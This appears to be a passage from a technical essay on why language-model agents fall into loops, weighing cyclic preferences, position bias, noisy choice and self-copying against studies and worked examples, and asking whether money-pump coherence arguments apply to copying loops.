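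Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started the current line of research in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented pairs in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were cyclic, though the choices were hypothetical.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then had to answer it. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of -0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

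The models' preferences also became stronger with capability, and by the formula above, stronger preferences alone reduce the number of cycles. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so their answers varied. The trend therefore doesn't show that less capable models have cyclic preferences, since they may have rankings that they follow less reliably.

### Choosing by position

Many models also tend to choose the option in a particular position, either first or second. Llama 3.3 70B was an extreme case. When choosing between descriptions of professional tasks, it favoured the first of two otherwise equal options by odds of 257 to 1. Because the order was random, a model that always takes the first option is choosing randomly between the tasks, and about a quarter of its triples will be cyclic.

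Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the strongly biased models, those with at least a 76% chance of choosing one position when the options are otherwise equal. For the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to -0.60 across the remaining 14 models. For the professional tasks, it was only -0.25 across 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

They still regard the unfiltered results as more representative, because the choices are inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair for measuring consistency, but a model that chooses by position has no preference between the options. Position bias could also drive a loop by itself. Suppose a program keeps asking an agent whether to keep its hotel or swap it, and always lists the swap second. A model that always takes the second option will swap forever, but it would never swap if the program listed the swap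 first.

A position bias can also produce a perfect ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge which of two wrongs was worse without writing out their reasoning. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which makes 21 pairs. They used six sets of examples in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

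In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Random answers would do this 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million) possible patterns of answers fit a ranking. The rankings were mostly weak, though. The model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets.

When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of presentation, 26 of the 30 comparisons also gave a different ranking or different cycles. In one comparison, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order. Comparing the two rankings shows that Grok favoured the same position both times in 18 of the 21 pairs. Yet each set of answers on its own fits a ranking perfectly. This can happen if the pairs follow the order of a list, because a model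 that always picks the first option then reproduces that order as its ranking.

Averaging over both orders and all six sets of examples gave four of the five models a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. The fifth, Llama 4, had cycles in 11 of its 35 triples, slightly more than the nine or so that random answers would produce. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact. That seems too harsh on averaging over both orders, which is a good way to cancel a position bias. Averaging over different sets of examples is more questionable, because it can create a ranking that the model doesn't follow with any one set.

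Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a simpler task, choosing between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They corrected for position by combining the results from both orders of the options. They then looked at triples in which two choices imply a third, as when choosing A over B and B over C implies choosing A over C. Eleven models made the implied choice in at least 95.7% of these triples, and four of them always did. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so in 85.7%. Making the third choice at random would match the implied choice 50% of the time.

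Models can be very consistent when comparing two numbers. But when both options were the same investment, several models, including Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put nearly all their probability on one position. Position can therefore still decide a choice between options that a model values about equally.

### Is there one ranking behind the noise?

A better test than counting cycles is to ask whether noise around a single ranking could produce the pattern of choices. Under many models of noise, the choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B. The condition is that

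$$\text{if } p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12,\quad\text{then } p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A and C are further apart in the ranking than A and B or B and C, so the choice between them should be at least as clear.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models. The models compared jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a driverless car might have to sacrifice. There were 50 items of each kind, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. For every triple, the researchers measured how far $p_{AC}$ fell short of the required value. They then simulated choices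 from a single noisy ranking 1,000 times to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce.

The observed shortfall was nearly always too large for that explanation. In one example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, showed an actual cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

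The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each version of the instructions and each order separately. In gpt-oss-20b's dilemmas, the average shortfall still exceeded the level expected from noise by about 2.6 percentage points. Pooling different prompts therefore can't be the only source of the violations. A position bias isn't ruled out, because when the order is fixed, the same item of each pair always comes first. The main test guards against this bias better because it used both orders equally often, so a constant bias cancels out.

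A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is also much weaker than a cycle. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 65% of the time, the condition fails, but the model still favours A over B and both over C. Such violations can come from a single ranking if some options are noisier than others, and the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows for this. Suppose a model's rating of joke A varies around an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, while it always rates B at 1 and C at 0. It will choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 69% of the time and B over C every time, which breaks the condition without a cycle. Unequal noise can't explain the case of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because it never changes which of two options the model favours overall.

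Chawla and colleagues think that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with the model's rankings in place of the voters'.

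A mixture of rankings usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. But mixtures don't explain every case. In the driverless-car dilemmas, the method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, and the model's violations still exceeded the noise level. Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures of rankings, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices.

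Most models were also inconsistent about city populations, which have a correct order, so the violations aren't specific to preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between ranking Denver third and 41st among the 50 cities. If a model's beliefs can vary like this, inconsistent moral choices could partly reflect unstable judgements about the facts of a case.

### Must a language model choose in cycles?

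Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models will have cyclic preferences no matter how much they are scaled. A model always spreads its probability over several possible answers, and Goldstein assumes that these probabilities correspond to uncertainty about which ranking is right. In his example, a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A-B-C and 0.2 each to B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. It therefore gives a probability of 0.6 to each of A over B, B over C and C over A. If someone asks about each pair in a separate conversation, greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, which produces a cycle that others could exploit for money.

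The example is valid, but the general claim doesn't follow from it, because uncertainty about the ranking needn't produce a cycle. Suppose a model gives A, B and C weights of 3, 2 and 1, and draws a ranking by picking one option after another in proportion to their weights. All six rankings are possible, and none has a probability above one third. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, so greedy decoding always follows the ranking A-B-C. Adding more options of this kind doesn't create a cycle. Measurements also show that cycles aren't inevitable in practice. For example, the four models mentioned earlier made every implied choice between investments.

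Goldstein points out that some inconsistency is unavoidable when a model samples its answers. But a cycle that appears once by chance is not a cyclic preference, because the next round of answers may contain no cycle, or one in the opposite direction.

Goldstein also accepts that the barrier disappears if the model makes all its choices in one conversation, because it can see its earlier choices and keep later ones consistent with them. Most agents have a record of their earlier choices, so the argument applies best to agents that have lost that record and to programs that give the model each choice in a new conversation.

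A mixture of rankings can form a cycle, but not a strong one when the model samples. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of the three steps add up to at most 2 and average at most two thirds. An agent with a cyclic preference has no such limit and could accept every step.

### Swapping back and forth

An agent can repeatedly undo its own work without anything like a cycle among its preferences. Suppose an agent favours A over B with a probability of 62%. A program offers it the choice again and again, and it decides afresh each time. It swaps whenever its new choice differs from the one before, which happens with probability

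$$2\times0.62\times0.38\approx0.47$$

In 100 offers, it will swap about 47 times, nearly as often as an agent that tosses a coin, which would swap 50 times. Yet the preference behind these swaps always favours A. It can't be cyclic, because a cycle needs at least three options.

A stronger preference reduces the swapping, but slowly at first. At 90%, the agent still swaps about 18 times in 100 offers, and at 99% about twice. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as strengthening the preference. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent that favoured A 62% of the time would favour it 92% of the time and swap about 15 times. Under greedy decoding, it would settle on A. A lower temperature therefore reduces this kind of swapping, although it makes token-level repetition loops worse.

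The same noise can make an agent cycle through three or more options, usually about equally often in each direction. A cyclic preference would instead favour one direction.

### A reviewer that never settles

Greedy decoding doesn't help if the model is inclined to change whatever it sees. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) gave two fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, short programs from coding competitions and asked them to fix any bugs, making clear that there might be none. They then repeatedly gave each model its own revised program to check again. In each round, the model saw only the current program, not its earlier changes.

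The models often broke programs that had passed every test. These are the rates per round under greedy decoding, for runs that began with a correct program:

| Model and method | Repairs a broken program | Breaks a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one edit at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, rewriting the whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, one edit at a time | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, rewriting the whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% |

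If Gemini's rates for single edits stayed constant, the program would be correct only about 17% of the time in the long run ($6.2/(6.2+29.3)$).

Under these conditions, a run that returns to an earlier program must repeat the same changes forever. Many runs did so, especially when the model made one edit at a time. Some of them alternated between a working program and a broken one. Neither copying nor a partly random choice can explain these cycles, since the context contains no earlier edits and the model always takes its most probable answer. (In other runs, the model got stuck repeating a sentence or a comment within a single answer, and Wang-Lin and colleagues counted these separately.)

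In one two-step cycle, Gemini changed the length of a piece of text from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Both times, its explanation contradicted the change. In the first round, it wrote that the length should be `l - k + 1` just before removing that formula.

If a model edits one program into another and then edits it back, no ranking of the two programs can make both edits improvements. A cyclic preference can't explain the edits either, because it requires at least three options. A tendency to find fault with whatever program is in the context would explain both edits. It would also be enough to explain a cycle through three or more programs, although a cyclic preference is possible in that case.

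Wang-Lin and colleagues also changed this tendency directly. They computed the average difference between Qwen's internal states for programs it confidently judged to have a bug and for those it confidently judged to be correct. Subtracting this difference while the model worked stopped it from editing at all, so it left correct programs intact but no longer repaired broken ones. In another example, subtracting a stronger version of the difference made the model accept a program that printed "Hello, Word!". Adding the difference made it report a bug in a correct "Hello, World!" program.

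This shows that a general inclination to see bugs affects how much the model edits. It is weaker evidence about what causes the cycles, because a model that makes no edits can't cycle, whatever the cause of the cycles is.

Larger and newer models may be better at leaving correct code alone, but they don't always make small changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs with a known bug and measured how much more code they changed than necessary. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Since all the programs had a bug, the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would ever stop editing a correct one.

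We would have to show Gemini both programs side by side, in both orders, to find out whether it prefers either version of the length formula. Wang-Lin and colleagues didn't do this, and the preference studies above used jokes, questions, investments and moral dilemmas rather than states from an agent's loop.

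## How can one tell what kind of loop an agent is in?

Showing a model its options side by side, outside the loop, is one of several tests that can help identify the cause of a loop. Most of these tests assume that choosing an action differs from copying it. An obvious objection is that a language model only produces tokens. When the hotel agent swaps A for B, the swap is a string of tokens whose probabilities depend on the context, just like the next copy of the shop notice. "Preference" may therefore be only a name for some of these probabilities.

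### What makes an action a choice?

The objection is right about the mechanism, but the same mechanism can respond to different things. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. Its example is a mouse between two icy squares. The mouse ends up on the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse knows this, it will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe also has a useful effect, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

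This suggests that an action in a loop is a choice to the extent that it changes with the consequences of the options when the pattern of the text is held fixed, and copying to the extent that it changes with the pattern when the consequences are held fixed. Both involve sampled tokens, but if B's price doubles, the hotel agent should keep A, whereas no change in the consequences would affect the output of the model writing the shop notice.

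A policy that is trained and then frozen is usually not an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A language model's weights are frozen too, but its context can include information about what has changed, so the tests have to describe any change there.

The difference is one of degree. As a rough illustration, let $p$ be the probability of repeating an action, $n$ the number of earlier copies in the context, and $g$ how much better the agent expects a repeat to turn out than the alternative. Suppose that

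$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c\,n+v\,g$$

where $c$ measures copying and $v$ measures how much the agent responds to consequences. With $c=0.5$, $v=1$ and $g=-2$, the agent repeats a bad action 18% of the time after one copy, 50% after four and 88% after eight. It starts out mostly choosing and ends up mostly copying. A much worse consequence could still stop it, since $g=-6$ would bring the 88% down to 12%.

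People are mixed cases too. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes people's tendency to repeat an action regardless of its past rewards. As the repetitions add up, this tendency weakens the influence of their goals.

The kind of loop is harder to identify when an agent treats its own history as evidence. If it has searched the same archive five times, it may infer that it had a good reason to. Changing the text of that history then also changes what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions. A test can reduce this problem by stating what each earlier action led to.

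### Seven tests

Each test starts from a context saved in the middle of a loop. The tester changes one thing, samples the next action many times and compares the results with those from the unchanged context. A good control group is easy to make because a model can be copied exactly. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend such copies as a baseline and point out that the tester has to compare repeated runs, because even identical copies vary in their replies.

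Here is what each cause should lead us to expect. These are predictions from the mechanisms, and real agents will often be mixtures.

| Test | Copying | Lost record | Fixed mistaken judgement | Noisy choice | Cyclic preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | Loop breaks sooner, unless the next step is almost certain | Little change if the agent clearly needs the result | Loop breaks sooner if the judgement is a close call | More switching | Cycle becomes less regular |
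| Reword the history | Fewer repeats | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Cut the repeats but keep their results | Fewer repeats | Fewer repeats | No change | No change | No change |
| Fresh-context test | Fewer repeats | Fewer repeats only if the description includes the lost result | Same action again | Same wavering | Same swap in each state |
| Inspect the runner-up option | Falls further behind with each lap | Stays equally far behind | Same option, equally far behind | Close behind | Depends on the state, but is the same on every lap |
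| Raise the price of another lap | Little change | Stops when the price exceeds the value of the result | Stops when the price exceeds the expected gain | Less switching | Stops when the price exceeds the gain from a swap |
| Give the same history to another model | Often repeats too | Usually repeats too | Repeats only if it makes the same mistake | Makes its own choice | Cycles only if it has the same preference |

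No single test separates all five causes. For example, cutting the repeats should help both an agent that copies and one that has lost a result. Rewording the history distinguishes these two, as does checking whether the result is still in the context. The runner-up test builds on Pipis and colleagues' finding that a network's second choice was fairly stable even though greedy decoding never selected it.

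Giving the history to another model may not show what kind of loop the agent is in, because a model that breaks out may have better judgement or may copy less. The frozen histories from web agents have the same problem.

### Taking the history apart

Gumaan's experiments with failed tool calls show which details of these tests matter. Shortening the error message, or adding a hint about how to correct the call, hardly changed the probability of a repeat. After the same call had failed twice, a repeat was about 28 times as probable as after one failure, and after three failures it was about 56 times as probable. Quoting the failed call in the error message roughly doubled the probability of a repeat.

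Replacing the call with only a note that the first attempt had failed reduced repetition about as much as replacing it with a full description of the error. We would expect this if the text of the call causes the repetition.

Gumaan also compared contexts in which the same call had failed with ones in which it had succeeded. In five of the six models, the outcome changed the log-probability of a repeat by less than 1, while the copying term ranged from about 9 to 22. A sensible agent wouldn't repeat the call in either case, since there is usually no need to after a success, so the small change isn't good evidence that the models ignored the consequences.

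In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B acted freely on 24 small office tasks under greedy decoding. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. This rose to 80% when the program deleted each failed attempt from the context. Deletion should have reduced repetition if the agent was copying its earlier attempts, but it also restored the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same context. Blocking only the exact text of failed calls reduced the rate to 8%.

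The model could repeat a bad call by copying it or by working it out again. A fresh-context test therefore has to state what the earlier attempts led to without reproducing them. Otherwise, the tester can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of missing information. If the agent writes summaries or keeps a memory file, the tester has to remove these too, because, as Schulz and Scheuber note, they are text that the system reads.

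In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied how much history an agent could see. Across eight games and simulated tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its whole history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. In a maze, the shorter history raised its score from 39.0 to 74.0. As the history grew, the model gave more weight to its own earlier replies, but not to the messages from the environment. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents imitate themselves, and that with the state held fixed, a longer history makes them do so more.

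This result fits copying better than a lost record, because the agent did better with less of its record. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 64.6 with the whole record and 66.0 with less of it, and did better with the whole record in two of the eight settings. These scores don't measure loops, though, and a longer record can also hurt an agent by distracting it with irrelevant text.

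### Changing the price of another lap

Psychologists have long used the price test on animals to separate habits from actions that aim at a result. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) trained rats to press one lever in response to one signal and a second lever in response to another. Both levers earned the same sugar pellets. The researchers then made the pellets unattractive to half of the rats with an injection that made them ill after eating. In a later test without pellets, these rats still pressed as often as the others.

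Turner and Balleine warn that such a result doesn't establish a habit by itself, because a confused animal would also fail to respond to the change. So they looked for positive evidence that the signal controlled the action, and found that the rats still mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal. They also checked that the pellets had lost their value. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others.

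Both checks apply to agents. If an agent keeps repeating a search after the price goes up, the tester should check whether the agent has taken in the new price. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) show in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits when the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value. For positive evidence of copying, the tester can put a different repeated search into the history and see whether the agent repeats that one.

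An agent may also care about what it loses by looping but be unable to find anything better to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that consistent failure can come from limited ability rather than a lack of goals. The test should therefore include an easy alternative, such as asking the user.

The model's instructions should stay the same at every price. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models for consistency by varying prices and budgets, and recommends fixing the model's role within each batch of questions. If a model plays a thrifty clerk in one question and a careless one in the next, its answers can't be expected to be consistent.

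### Which way round does the loop go?

For loops through three or more states, there is another test that uses the direction of travel. Suppose an agent has a single ranking, with a value $u$ for each hotel, and its choices are noisy. If it holds hotel $X$ and a program offers it $Y$, it swaps with probability

$$P(X\to Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_Y-u_X)}}$$

This is logistic noise, a standard way to model imperfect choices. A better hotel is more likely to attract a swap, but the agent sometimes moves to a worse one. The probability of swapping one way, divided by that of swapping back, is

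$$\frac{P(X\to Y)}{P(Y\to X)}=e^{u_Y-u_X}$$

Now compare the lap A-B-C-A with the same lap in reverse, A-C-B-A. Multiplying the ratios for the three steps gives

$$e^{(u_B-u_A)+(u_C-u_B)+(u_A-u_C)}=e^0=1$$

The agent may occasionally go round the loop, but the values cancel, so it is equally likely to do so in either direction, however strong the ranking is. With values of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, a lap in each direction has a probability of about 6.4%.

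A cyclic preference produces a direction. If the agent favours the next hotel 70% of the time at every step, the forward lap has a probability of $0.7^3=0.343$ and the reverse lap $0.3^3=0.027$. The forward lap is therefore

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3\approx 12.7$$

times as likely. We don't need to wait for complete laps to measure this. Asking about each of the three pairs 100 times would be enough to place the ratio between about 6 and 27, with 95% confidence.

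The program has to ask each question in a fresh context. If the transcript contains A-B-C-A-B, the agent is likely to copy the pattern and choose C next, so the loop will have a direction even if the agent has no preference. The program also has to present each pair in both orders, since a position bias could produce the same ratio.

The cancellation is exact only for logistic noise. With normally distributed noise, a single ranking can make one direction somewhat more likely. For example, if the values are 0, 1 and 2 and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, one direction is 1.5 times as likely as the other. So one should also check whether the agent favours the next option more than half the time at every step, since neither kind of noise can produce that pattern from one ranking. Switching between several rankings still can, but if the three steps are equally strong,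 the probability of favouring the next option can't exceed two thirds at each step, and the ratio can't exceed 8.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured almost the same quantity. They gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as "WIZARDS", and asked for another. Each prompt contained only the current word, so this was close to a fresh-context test. In 20,000 attempts, they found 140 triples of words with moves between every pair, and the forward and reverse laps were equally likely within the margin of error. The same was true of 620 triples for an agent that proposed formulas to fit data. It was not true for an agent that moved between meaningless strings of digits.

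This suggests that models don't usually drift round in one direction, but it is weak evidence about preferences. A model that always produces the same few favourite words, whatever word it receives, would also pass the test. The balance wasn't perfect either. For the words, the correlation between the fitted values and the observed moves was 0.77, below the 0.90 that Song and colleagues would expect from perfect balance with the same amount of data.

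Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". A single ranking can explain this, since a model that must name a different word from the last each time will alternate between its two top-ranked words. The direction test can't help with such loops, because a loop of two states is the same in both directions.

### Warning signs in terminal agents

Another possible clue is a fall in the agent's uncertainty before a loop. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured action entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next action, in agents that work through a command line. Entropy fell gradually, starting tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself. By comparing recent actions with normal behaviour, they could warn of a loop before it began.

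They also tried two remedies: summarising the history, and adaptive temperature, which makes sampling more random when the risk of a loop is high. These are the shares of runs that looped:

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

The two remedies differed in their effect on task success and in how well they worked across models. Duan, Shieh and colleagues infer that looping is closely tied to how agents represent and reason about their changing situation, and is not merely a sampling artifact.

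The conclusion is plausible, since most loops persisted at the higher temperature, especially in Klear, although a larger increase might have broken more of them. But the results don't establish the conclusion, because each remedy could work for several reasons. A higher temperature can break up copying, and can also make an agent abandon a mistaken judgement that it only slightly favoured over the alternatives. Summarising removes repeated text, shortens the context and restates the situation. If summarising helps because it removes the repeated text, that is evidence of copying, and the agent may understand its situation no better than before.

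Wan and colleagues separated some of these effects by comparing summarising the old rounds with deleting them. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the whole history, 68.8 with summaries and 68.9 with deletion, so the summaries themselves apparently contributed little. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, summarising nearly doubled the share of looping runs for the same model, probably because the summaries left out results that it still needed. Summarising can therefore reduce loops or cause them, depending on what the summaries leave out.

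A remedy may also work only because it disturbs the agent. In Zenkri and Brock's puzzle, false reports made loops less common up to an error rate of 40%, but loops became more common again above that rate.

The fall in entropy is also ambiguous. It begins long before the agent repeats an action exactly, so exact copying can't explain why it starts. But the agent may already be copying the form of its earlier commands while varying the details, which would make many tokens easier to predict. Entropy would also fall if the agent were becoming more certain of a mistaken plan. The low entropy during the loops in *TIDE* has the same two possible explanations. Rewording the history at the first alarm would help to distinguish them, because entropy should rise again if the agent was copying its earlier wording.

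### Diagnosing the five searches

Suppose we take the agent that searched five times for "Hartley invoice March" and found nothing, save its context after the fifth search, and sample the next action 100 times under each condition. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the model receives | Samples that repeat the search |
|---|---|
| Saved transcript, temperature 1 | 82 |
| Saved transcript, temperature 1.5 | 73 |
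| Searches replaced by a note that five attempts found nothing | 31 |
| Fresh context with the task and the same note | 30 |
| Fresh context with the task only | 91 |
| Saved transcript, with a charge of £5 per search | 80 |
| Fresh context with the note and the £5 charge | 4 |

The saved transcript contains all five results, so the agent hasn't lost its record. The loop has only one state, so a cyclic preference can't explain it and the direction test doesn't apply.

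Raising the temperature is almost no help in telling which kind of loop an agent is in. If two options start at 82% and 18%, the temperature formula lowers the first to about 73% at a temperature of 1.5, whatever made it more likely.

The note is much more informative because it gives the same facts as the transcript without the repeated calls. With the note, repeats fall from 82 to 31, whereas an agent with a fixed belief that the next search would work should have stayed near 82. Removing the rest of the transcript makes no further difference, so the effect seems to come from the five calls. The 91 repeats with the task alone don't indicate a loop, because searching is the sensible first step for an agent that doesn't know about the earlier attempts.

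The results with the £5 charge fit this explanation. In the fresh context, the agent rarely searches when it has to pay and asks the user for help instead, so it understands the price and has an alternative. With the saved transcript, the charge makes no clear difference, since a gap of two samples in 100 could easily be chance. Before relying on this, we would ask the model at the end of the saved transcript what another search costs. Suppose it answers "£5" in 97 of 100 samples.

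As a last check, we replace the five searches in the transcript with five for "Hartley invoice May", which also found nothing. The user still wants the March invoice, so no sensible judgement about the task would lead the agent to search for May again, but it does so in 77 of 100 samples.

This agent is therefore mostly copying, but in the fresh context with the note, it still searches again 30% of the time when searching is free. This share depends on the price, so it probably reflects a weak judgement that another attempt is worthwhile. At 30%, the agent would make about 0.4 further searches on average, whereas at 82% it makes about 4.6, even if the probability stops rising. The judgement may have led to the second search, but copying accounts for most of the later ones.

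## Why does the difference matter for coherence arguments?

With a £5 charge and an 80% chance of repeating the search each time, the invoice agent would make four more searches on average and spend £20. Given the same facts in a fresh context, it would spend about 20p. The loop therefore wastes money by the agent's own standards. In the well-known coherence arguments, agents lose money like this because of faulty preferences, but nothing seems to be wrong with this agent's preferences.

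A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency will do worse by its own standards. The best-known example is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it with what it started with and less money.

### A money pump, swap by swap

Suppose the hotel agent has a booking at A and 10 coins, and the booking site charges one coin per swap. The agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay for the swap.

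| Lap | After the first swap | After the second swap | After the third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 9 coins | C, 8 coins | A, 7 coins |
| 2 | B, 6 coins | C, 5 coins | A, 4 coins |
| 3 | B, 3 coins | C, 2 coins | A, 1 coin |

After nine swaps, the agent is back at A with one coin. It could have stayed there and kept all ten, yet each swap got it a hotel it preferred to the one it had, even after the fee. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the same kind of example, in which a professor pays a dean $20 for each change of contract and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

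The pump depends on several assumptions. The agent has to value coins, since Gustafsson notes that it isn't irrational to give away money one doesn't care about. Its preferences have to stay the same throughout. It must also prefer each new hotel to the last by more than the fee. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some tiny amount for it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that even the smallest possible payment might be too much. The exploiter could instead offer trades that carry only a very small chance of losing a coin, but nobody can physically produce arbitrarily small probabilities either.

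Finally, the agent judges each swap as if it were the only choice it will ever make. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice.

### An agent that looks ahead

Gustafsson doesn't find this simple version convincing, because an agent that knows the offers in advance can often avoid the loss. Suppose the site will offer B for A, then C for B, then A for C. Only the last swap costs a coin, and refusing an offer ends the deal. The agent can reason backwards that if it held C, it would pay the coin to get A. Swapping B for C would therefore leave it with A and nine coins, and it prefers B with ten. So it accepts the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

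Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a pump that also works on agents that look ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson prefers a later version, the upfront money pump, because it doesn't require the agent to trust its own judgement after it has already chosen irrationally. The site makes up to three offers, and accepting one ends the deal:

1. Keep A and pay one coin.
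2. Swap A for C.
3. Swap A for B.

The agent would accept the third offer because it prefers B to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between C and B, and the agent would take C. The first offer is then a choice between A with nine coins and C with ten, so the agent pays a coin for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers, the payment can exceed a million dollars.

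This agent's log would contain one needless payment and no loop. An agent can therefore have cyclic preferences, and lose money because of them, without looping. It would make the nine swaps in the table only if it were also short-sighted.

Some critics of money pumps argue that an intelligent agent would decide at the start to keep A, remember the decision and stick to it, even if that meant refusing a hotel it preferred at the time. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that such a refusal would be irrational, because the agent's preference already reflects everything it cares about. This reply relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. Once the chance to keep A for free has gone, it is a sunk cost. The argument therefore lets the agent have a memory but assumes that the past shouldn't count for its own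 sake.

A copying agent breaks this principle whatever its preferences are. Even when two transcripts leave it with the same options and knowledge, it will choose differently if one of them contains five copies of a search. The money-pump argument can't be used to diagnose this fault, because one of its premises is that the agent doesn't have it.

### Losing money without an exploiter

An agent can lose money without anyone trying to exploit it. The booking site, for example, may charge every customer the same fee for a change. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose classes they can't attend. The assistant wants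 the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but it weighs these differently in each comparison.

Such losses can occur without a trade. Grace compares them to those of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other, and of a company that goes through three chief executives with conflicting plans. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* raises the possibility that people are pumped for labour, time or attention rather than money. An agent that revises a file, changes it back and revises it again similarly wastes tokens and time, although its preferences may not be the reason.

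### Is a copying loop a money pump?

There is a good case that coherence arguments apply to repetition loops too. The invoice agent gives up something it values and gets nothing for it, which is the kind of harm these arguments warn about. Whatever the cause of the loop, someone who charged for searches and could write to the agent's context could exploit it by pasting in five paid searches and collecting the fees for the next few. We also can't observe a language model's preferences directly. If "preference" just means what an agent is disposed to choose, then a stable disposition to pay for another search is a preference for another search. "Copying" then only describes how the model implements that preference, and human preferences have mechanical causes too.

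The case against starts with Gustafsson's claim that the argument targets the structure of the agent's preferences, not the choice to pay. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. The agent doesn't have to store all these rankings, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum, but it needs a procedure that would produce them. When the invoice agent compares its options in a fresh context, it ranks asking the user above paying £5 for another search, but the copying overrides this ranking.

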